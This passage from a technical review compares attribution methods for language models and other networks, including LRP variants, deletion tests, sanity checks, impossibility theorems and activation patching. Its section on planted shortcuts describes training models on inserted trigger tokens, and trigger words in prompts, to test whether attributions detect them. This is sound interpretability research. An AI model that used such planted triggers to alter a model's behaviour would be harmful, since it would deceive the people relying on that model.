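| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the input) | 0.25 | −2.22 |
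| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Grad-CAM (last layer's attention times its gradient) | −0.82 | 2.01 |

The standard errors are at most 0.05 for film reviews and 0.15 for Wikipedia, so AttnLRP's lead is not due to chance. About half of its advantage over CP-LRP comes from sending relevance through the attention weights. Changing only the attention rules raised CP-LRP's scores to 2.09 and 9.49, and the rest of the gain came from the gated MLPs. An independent comparison, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), found a smaller difference on 60 real failures of language models. AttnLRP scored 1.7 tokens and CP-LRP 2.0 on the paper's perturbation measure. The paper calls this difference marginal and concludes that either method is adequate for diagnosing failures.

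Bakish and colleagues reported further gains for PA-LRP, which also assigns relevance to token positions. The table gives their results for restoring tokens from most to least relevant. A larger area under the output curve and a smaller error are better.

| Model and task | Area, AttnLRP | Area, PA-LRP | Error, AttnLRP | Error, PA-LRP | Error, position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.796 | 7.63 | 6.52 | 6.79 |
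| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.806 | 8.07 | 4.92 | 3.92 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.377 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.562 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Most of these gains are small. Bakish and colleagues' full method cut the error on Tiny-LLaMa by 39%. They report a cut of 51%, but that figure comes from the maps made from position alone. When they pruned tokens instead of restoring them, the full method's error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 against 4.03).

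It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from position. When Bakish and colleagues left out the step that adds up positive relevance layer by layer, the area on LLaMa 2-7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. That step may matter as much as the positional relevance.

### What the damage does

A token with a zero embedding still takes part in the computation. In LLaMa 2, a vector of zeros stays zero after normalisation and produces a query of zeros, which gives every key the same score. In the first layer, the token's position therefore attends equally to itself and every earlier position, and receives the average of their values.

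The result of a test can depend on the kind of damage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve

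$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 79\%$$

of the signal. With filler words in the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%. Basu and Chakraborty then compared the chosen tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The chosen words beat 92% of the random sets under deletion and 68% under replacement.

One study compared attention weights and gradients with random tokens on seven language models and four English datasets. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attention weights of a Llama 3.2 model beat random tokens 86% of the time under deletion but only 43% under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model did better under replacement (92% against 71%). Attention and gradients lost to random tokens more often than they won in 18 of the 56 deletion set-ups, though in 16 of these they won at least 40% of the time. Tests without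 a random comparison miss such failures, because removing most of a text nearly always lowers the score.

Basu and Chakraborty did not test LRP, so their results do not contradict AttnLRP's. But Achtibat and colleagues used only zeros as the replacement, and differences as large as those Basu and Chakraborty found could change the ranking of methods with similar scores. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still uses zeroed tokens to test attributions for newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

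*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several attempts to fix the problem. ROAR retrains the model on damaged inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on them. In both cases, the test then applies to a different model from the one in use. ROAD instead fills in the deleted regions, because the shape of a deleted region can itself reveal the correct class.

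Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, not their size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this puts dense maps at a disadvantage, because a little noise can swap the order of tokens with similar scores. The paper uses this to explain its own method's weaker results, but the point seems right. A map that gives "keys" 2.9 and "cabinet" 0.1 does as well in a deletion test as one that gives them 1.6 and 1.4, though the first gives nearly all the credit to "keys" and the second splits it almost evenly.

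A test must also measure the output that the map explains. If a map explains the choice between "are" and "is", a deletion test should track the difference between the two logits, not the logit of "are" alone. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes this a general requirement. In its test, rankings beat random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The gap between the sum of the scores and the output correlated only weakly with the test results (−0.26 and −0.22), so conservation is a poor guide to the quality of a ranking.

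### Answers in a passage

Achtibat and colleagues also ran a known-answer test, using questions whose answer appears in a given passage. AttnLRP gave its highest score to a token in the answer in 96% of cases on Mixtral 8x7b and 94% on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 50% and 91% for CP-LRP. AtMan reached 86% and 88%, although it did worse than a random order on film reviews, so a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

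Achtibat and colleagues count this as a test of plausibility and concede that it is "not entirely accurate" to assume the model relies only on the answer tokens.

### The subject of the verb

Subject-verb agreement offers a better-defined answer. Arras and colleagues started from almost 30,000 Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors between subject and verb. They marked the subject with an automatic parser and discarded doubtful cases, which left about 29,000 sentences. For each one that a model got right, they explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and compared the scores with the position of the subject. They used four measures:

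| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | How often the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens |
| Mean reciprocal rank | The average of 1/rank for the subject, so first place counts 1 and second place 0.5 |
| Relevance mass | The share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject |
| Per-token accuracy | The share of tokens with the expected sign: positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest |

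The mean reciprocal ranks on the six models were as follows. ALTI-Logit has no results for BERT, whose design it does not support.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
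| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient×input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The best method depends on the model family. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scores 0.81 and AttnLRP 0.63, but on Llama-3.2-1B AttnLRP scores 0.81 and ALTI-Logit 0.62. Plain gradients score slightly higher than AttnLRP on BERT base but close to chance on the Llama models. Gradient×input does about as well as random scores on GPT-2 small (0.353 against 0.360).

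Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models are built from mostly similar parts. In their heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gives a lot of relevance to the start-of-text marker, which could push the subject into second place. But ALTI-Logit also scores lower than AttnLRP in the pointing game (0.69 against 0.88 on Llama-3.2-1B), where second place gets full credit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

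Even the best method for each model places only 22% to 41% of the positive relevance on the subject, and for both GPT-2 models that method is CP-LRP, not ALTI-Logit. The remaining relevance may be noise, or it may reflect real influence from other words. Per-token accuracy was useless. Gradient×input scored highest on it for every model, but mostly near 0.5, the score that guessing would give. Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient gets nearly every token except the subject wrong, because a length is never negative. Arras and colleagues conclude that relevance should not be expected to change sign between the subject and the rest of the sentence.

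Errors in the answer key can affect scores as much as the choice of method. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to another subject. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81 with corrected labels.

A correct label still does not prove that the model used the subject. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also marks the plural, and in a longer sentence an earlier verb may do so. If the model relies on such a word, a faithful map scores lower for showing it. The attractors reduce this risk by ruling out copying the number of the nearest noun. All methods are tested on the same sentences, so unexpected cues would distort the comparison only if they favoured one method over another.

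### Planted shortcuts

Training a model to use a particular cue can avoid this uncertainty, much as the arithmetic task for LSTMs forced the network to use two numbers. Bastings and colleagues did this with ordinary text classifiers. They inserted artificial tokens into some film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest case, one token determined the label. In harder cases, a token counted only if another was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

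They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts where the label depended only on the planted tokens, every one of these models was right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. An attribution method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over datasets and shortcut types.

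| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

As in the agreement benchmark, which methods do best depends on the model. Gradient length works on BERT, but on the LSTM it often finds only one of two tokens. Gradient×input is perfect for single tokens on the LSTM but poor on BERT. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline match gradient×input exactly on BERT, probably because BERT normalises its embeddings first. Shrinking all the embeddings towards zero then changes the size of the gradients but not their direction, so the ranking of the tokens stays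 the same.

Even a small change, averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length, lowered the result on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues trained one model per setting and did not test LRP. A made-up token that determines the label by itself is an unusually clear cue, so success here may not carry over to weaker cues.

Later work uses more natural shortcuts and other kinds of model. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) planted trigger words in a prompt's examples and looked for them by masking one word at a time. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts. It found that such shortcuts change what attention heads attend to and what they add to the output. It built a method that picks out the affected heads and then scores the tokens those heads attend to, and compared this method with integrated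 gradients and LIME.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers that take an image and a text. Its method divides a prediction among the image, the text and their interaction, then flags predictions with an unusual division. A planted line beginning with "Site:" raised the text's average share from 41% to 73%. With a strict threshold, the method detected every image shortcut and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold detected 81% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4% to 7% of clean inputs. These rates are rough because each group had only 10 to 15 inputs.

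### What a high score supports

AttnLRP's score of 0.81 on Llama-3.2-1B is good evidence that its maps usually identify the subject when this model chooses between two verb forms. The score is little evidence of how well AttnLRP works on GPT-2, where it scored 0.63, or on the same Llama model when it answers questions. Someone who wants to rely on maps for a new model would do better to test several methods on that model, using a planted cue similar to the one they suspect it uses, than to choose the method that scored best on a published benchmark.

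Such a test also supports only claims about inputs. A method that ranks "keys" first gets a perfect score whether the model has learned the grammar or just agrees with the first noun. Arras and colleagues restricted their benchmark to input tokens because the right answer is easy to specify there. No one can tell in advance, by reading the sentence, how relevant a neuron or an attention head should be.

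## Formal requirements that relevance scores fail

We can check whether a method is consistent even without knowing the correct scores for neurons and attention heads. Researchers have proposed requirements that any sound method should meet. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and a network's scores should change when its weights do. Several LRP variants fail such requirements, but some failures matter more than others.

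### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, called the first of these requirements implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, a method should give them the same attributions. Gradient×input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all meet this requirement because they use only the network's outputs and the gradients of those outputs with respect to the input. LRP can fail it because it also uses values inside the network, which can differ between two networks with identical outputs.

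The basic rule is safe in ReLU networks, where it equals gradient×input. The γ-rule is not. For positive inputs, the following two networks both compute $x_1 - x_2$:

$$y = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At the input (3, 1), the basic rule gives relevances of (3, −1) for both networks. With $\gamma = 1$, the γ-rule gives (2.4, −0.4) for the first network and (2, 0) for the second, so $x_2$ is evidence against the output in the first and irrelevant in the second.

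In transformers, the products inside attention cause a further problem. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, Weiqiu You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the two factors, violates implementation invariance. Their example is $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, which a network can compute as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ or as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Both networks output 24, but the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the other inputs in the first network. In the second, it gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 to each of the others.

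| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half split, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, gradient×input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Each half split gives the two factors their Shapley values for that product, but in the example, the final scores after two splits are not Shapley values for the whole function.

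To see how much this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the softmax. Its output is $QK^\top V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and a program can start by multiplying either the first two matrices or the last two. They built one network for each order, gave both the same weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical maps for both networks.

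Integrated gradients passed this test, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two networks. The figure of 0.79 does not apply to ordinary language models, because a softmax between the two products prevents the regrouping.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. then studied BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores, then measured how well other methods' scores correlated with these reference scores. They also ran deletion tests, in which a larger gap between the two deletion curves is better.

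| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP's scores correlate much better with leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP's do, but AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the two methods correlate almost equally well with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP has the larger deletion gap.

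You et al. read the low correlations as errors in LRP and blame the softmax rule in particular. The IMDB column suggests that the reference, leave-one-out, is part of the problem. Both LRP variants have about twice its deletion gap, even though leave-one-out is defined by deletion. The verdict is often repeated in long reviews, and leave-one-out misses redundant cues, so a method could disagree with it on such texts and still rank the tokens well. The SST result therefore shows that CP-LRP better predicts the effect of removing one token from a short sentence, but not that it is more faithful in general.

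Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's in one group of layers at a time also gives mixed results. On SST, holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55 in the last six of BERT's twelve layers, but only to 0.29 in the first six. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and late layers. But on IMDB, the change helped most in the first seven to nine layers, where it raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, and it lowered the correlation to 0.20 when made only in the last two. The comparison also replaces the half split and the softmax rule together, so it cannot separate their effects.

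### When scores should depend on the implementation

Someone who studies mechanisms could reject implementation invariance. Two networks that reach the same output by different steps have different mechanisms, so their descriptions should differ too. In pythia-1b, the head that carried a subject's grammatical number changed during training, while the model's choice of verbs hardly changed. A method based only on outputs would not detect the change in heads.

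This is a good defence of scores for internal components, because the unit $x_1 x_2$ exists in only one of the two networks and should be listed as a component only there. It is a weaker defence of the input scores. The relevance of $x_3$ is 12 in the network where its path passes through one split and 6 in the network where it passes through two, but removing $x_3$ brings the output to zero in both. With linear attention, the model doesn't learn the order of multiplication. A programmer chooses it, often to save computation on long texts. A difference in scores between two implementations is informative only when an experiment on the networks would also show a corresponding difference, such as a component whose removal has an effect in one and not in the other.

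### Maps that ignore the later layers

A second requirement is that scores should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They randomized all layers at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output downwards. A map that stays the same after the network has lost its abilities can't be explaining those abilities. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, was among the methods that failed, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

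*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many versions of LRP fail as well, and proved why for the rule that counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The map at the bottom then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall strength can vary.

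The small network with $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ illustrates this. At the inputs (2, 1), the positive rule gives ⅔ of the relevance of $h_1$ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, and it gives all the relevance of $h_2$ to $x_1$. The basic rule gives the same shares for $h_1$, but 2 and −1 for $h_2$. Suppose a deep network has these shares in every layer, and all the relevance starts in either the first or the second unit in the top layer.

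| Layers passed | Positive rule, from unit 1 | Positive rule, from unit 2 | Basic rule, from unit 1 | Basic rule, from unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 2, −1 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.11, −0.11 | −0.67, 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.74 | 4.47, −3.47 |

After five layers, the positive rule gives almost the same map for both starting points, because the difference between the maps shrinks to a third of its size in each layer. Under the basic rule, the difference grows by a third in each layer. This preserves information about where the relevance came from, but it also amplifies noise. The γ-rule lies between the two. With $\gamma = 1$, the difference shrinks to two thirds of its size in each layer of this example.

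Sixt and colleagues tested a wider family of rules that weight the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts mark the positive and negative contributions. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive rule. Convergence was measured by inserting pairs of random relevance vectors at a high layer and checking how closely the vectors aligned as they were propagated down through the network. The networks included the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

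| Rule | Influence of the later layers on the map's pattern |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Vanishes, as the theorem predicts |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Nearly vanishes |
| $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Shrinks less on VGG-16, still considerably on ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| Basic rule in the final layers, αβ-rule below | Can rescale regions of the map on VGG-16, but not change their details |
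| Basic rule | Remains |
| DeepLIFT | Remains |

DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, avoids this convergence because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

On an ordinary photograph, the positive rule gives almost the same map for VGG-16's "Persian cat" score as for its "King Charles spaniel" score. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because standard test images contain a single object, so a map that marks the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

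CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the ε-rule in the linear layers of language models. The theorem does not apply to these methods because the ε-rule can assign negative shares of relevance. The theorem is a greater concern for methods that keep only positive contributions throughout, such as the one Voita and colleagues used on translation models.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) alternatively interprets such relevance maps as representing the input information used in a decision, rather than as scores for the inputs. This interpretation may justify the maps, but it gives up the claim that relevance measures contribution.

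### Flaws in the randomisation check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied to these criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them had also worked on the original LRP paper. They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on tests that randomise the model. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues covered the highest-scoring image regions with blurred patches, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients.

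One cause is the way researchers compare the maps. A common measure of similarity between two image patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that ignored the model and produced random numbers would pass with top marks. The check therefore favours noisy methods, including those based on gradients.

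The other cause is that randomising the upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, the patch stays irrelevant whatever the weights above them. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, much of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups contain the same number of activations, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's, the group with the smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of making the greater positive contribution to a unit with random weights. A faithful relevance map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation.

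Binder and colleagues accept that a map has to change when the model's behaviour does, but they conclude that the check can show only whether randomisation has an effect and should not be used to rank methods that pass it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports this caution. It repeated the check on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so a method's failure on one task may be due to the task rather than the method.

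None of this accounts for the cat and spaniel example, in which an intact network gives two different outputs but the maps for them are almost identical. Noise can't explain the similarity, because it can only make maps look less alike. The corresponding check for a language model is to compute maps for several unrelated candidates for the next word. If the maps hardly differ, they don't explain why the model chose one word over another.

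### How free the reference points are

Deep Taylor decomposition derives each of LRP's rules from a choice of reference point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines how much freedom the theory leaves. It distinguishes two cases by whether the reference point moves when the layer's input changes slightly.

If it stays where it is, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference point $\tilde{x}$, plus whatever relevance remains at that point:

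$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

When the reference point is zero and no relevance remains, the result is gradient×input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

If the reference point moves, its own rate of change enters the calculation. Take a single unit with activation $a$, whose relevance is $w(a - \tilde{a})$. To continue downwards, one needs the slope of this relevance, which is $w(1 - d\tilde{a}/da)$. Each of the following definitions selects the same reference point when $a = 4$:

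| Definition of $\tilde{a}$ | Value at $a = 4$ | Slope of the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | $w$ |
| $a - 3$ | 1 | $0$ |
| $9 - 2a$ | 1 | $3w$ |

The unit's relevance is $3w$ in all three cases, but the amount that reaches the layer below ranges from nothing to three times the ordinary amount, and other definitions would give other factors. If the definition can be chosen freely for each unit, any map can be obtained. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify any explanation is insufficient.

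In practice, LRP avoids this calculation by treating the factor $c_j$ between a unit's activation and its relevance as a constant. This is correct only if the reference point lies in the same linear piece of the network as the input. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a random network with three layers and ten inputs. With $\gamma = 1$, only 39% of the γ-rule's reference points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for being in the same piece. At about 14% of the reference points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so the step between the two points could not account for any of the output. Applying the theory layer by layer does not help, because they also prove that this never enlarges the region from which the reference point can be chosen. The problem would probably be worse in deeper networks, which have smaller linear pieces.

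Arras and colleagues had found the positive rule the best of several methods at marking the right object in a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, which seemed to support the rule. Sixt and Landgraf revisited this result by training a similar model, with an accuracy of 93.47%, and explaining its scores for the right answer and for a wrong answer to the same question. The maps looked the same for both answers and changed only when the question changed, because the model combines the question with the image features early on, below the layers whose influence is lost. A map could therefore pass a localisation test without depending on which answer it was meant to explain.

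The critique removes a reason to trust the rules before testing them. Deletion tests and planted cues can still show how well a particular rule works on a particular model. The critique also weakens the derivation of the signal-take-all rule for LSTM gates, which relies on the same theory, but it doesn't undermine the experiments in which that rule did well.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

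Some methods meet each requirement discussed so far, while others don't. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that meeting two popular requirements can itself make it harder to tell from a feature's attribution alone how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of a loan.

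The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution $\mu$, which may be a single baseline input:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must get the same score it would get from $f_j$ alone.

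The theorem also requires the baseline to give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models to contain piecewise linear functions with any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood. The class of ReLU networks meets the second requirement. The theorem then limits any procedure that uses the attribution to decide between any two candidate behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. The procedure's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, plus its lowest probability over all models with the second, is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

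The proof works by constructing pairs of models. Suppose there is one feature with value 1, and the baseline is 0. Connect the following points with straight lines:

| Input | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Second model | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Near the input, the first model rises and the second falls. Both have the attribution $f(1) - f(0) = 0$ by completeness, so no procedure that uses only the attribution can distinguish them. Changing either model's value at 0 could give it any other attribution without changing its behaviour near 1. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature at a time.

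This describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the software for Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, averaged gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

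### Whether the theorem covers LRP

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. They do not discuss LRP, and their definition of an attribution method excludes most of it, because scores may depend only on the model's function, the baseline and the input. A method that gives $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ and $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ different scores does not meet this definition, since the two expressions are the same function.

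| Method | Depends only on the function | Complete | Covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient, gradient×input, LIME | Yes | No | No |
| Basic rule in a ReLU network | Yes | Only without biases | No |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | No | No | No |
| DeltaTrace | No | Yes | Not as stated |

The basic rule conserves the output in ReLU networks without biases, but these networks are not rich enough for the theorem to apply. With one input, such a network is a straight line on either side of zero, so it cannot bend at 0.9. Adding biases allows such bends, but then the inputs' scores no longer add up to the output. For the two models in the example, the basic rule gives different scores, 1 and −1, which are the input times the slope.

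Forcing the scores to add up would remove this information. Some versions of LRP spread the share of every bias over the inputs, so the single input would receive the whole output, which is 1 in both models. DeltaTrace's scores add up to the change from a reference input, so with a reference of 0 it would give 0 for both. The theorem doesn't formally cover either method, but with a single input the score has to equal the total. Conservation, the requirement LRP started from, can therefore make the scores less informative about the effect of a small change.

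How much this matters depends on the question. Sarpong and Commey argue that most failures of attribution occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Relevance divides up an output that the model has already produced. Whether the output would rise if a feature rose slightly is a different question, and an odd one for text, because few small changes to a word's embedding correspond to another word. Still, readers who see "keys" in red may infer that a singular noun would have produced "is", and the theorem is a reason to test that inference by running the model on "The key to the cabinet".

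Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check in general. They calculate that if a model has ten features and its output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether it reacts to a small change in those features, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) say that the theorem does not apply to their method because it learns its ranking by optimising the task itself.

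*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group, so a ranking faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. Averaging over many models restores stability, but the average no longer describes any one of them. Someone who wants to know how a single trained model works would lose accurate information by averaging, because the instability reflects real differences between the models.

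## Scoring internal components and checking by intervention

There are no known correct values to compare with LRP's scores for attention heads and neurons, but one can check the scores by changing a component's output and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Attention heads in a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to score the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. For each word the model chose, they added up the relevance of all entries in a head's output and divided by the layer's total. They then averaged the results over all the words in a set of translations. Because each score is a share of its layer's total, the scores can rank heads within a layer but not across layers.

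In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest, and most of these had recognisable roles. Some attended to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head linked verbs to their subjects with 77% accuracy, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common relative position. Another head, in the first layer, attended to the rarest words in the sentence. LRP ranked it first in its layer, but a ranking by how sharply heads attend would have missed it because it spread its attention widely.

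As a check, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty for every open gate. On English-to-Russian translation of news, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Training removed the heads with clear roles last, and every role was still present when 17 heads remained.

This is better evidence that the roles matter than that the LRP ranking is correct. The encoder kept learning while it lost heads, and some roles moved to other heads, as when heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar. A direct test of the ranking would keep the model's weights fixed, change one head at a time and compare the effects with the LRP scores.

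### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is such a test. It runs the model on two prompts, saves a component's activation from the second, and inserts it into the run on the first. Let $n(x)$ be the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. The effect of the component, averaged over many pairs of prompts, is

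$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(x_{\text{orig}} \,\big|\, n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})\big) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{orig}})\Big]$$

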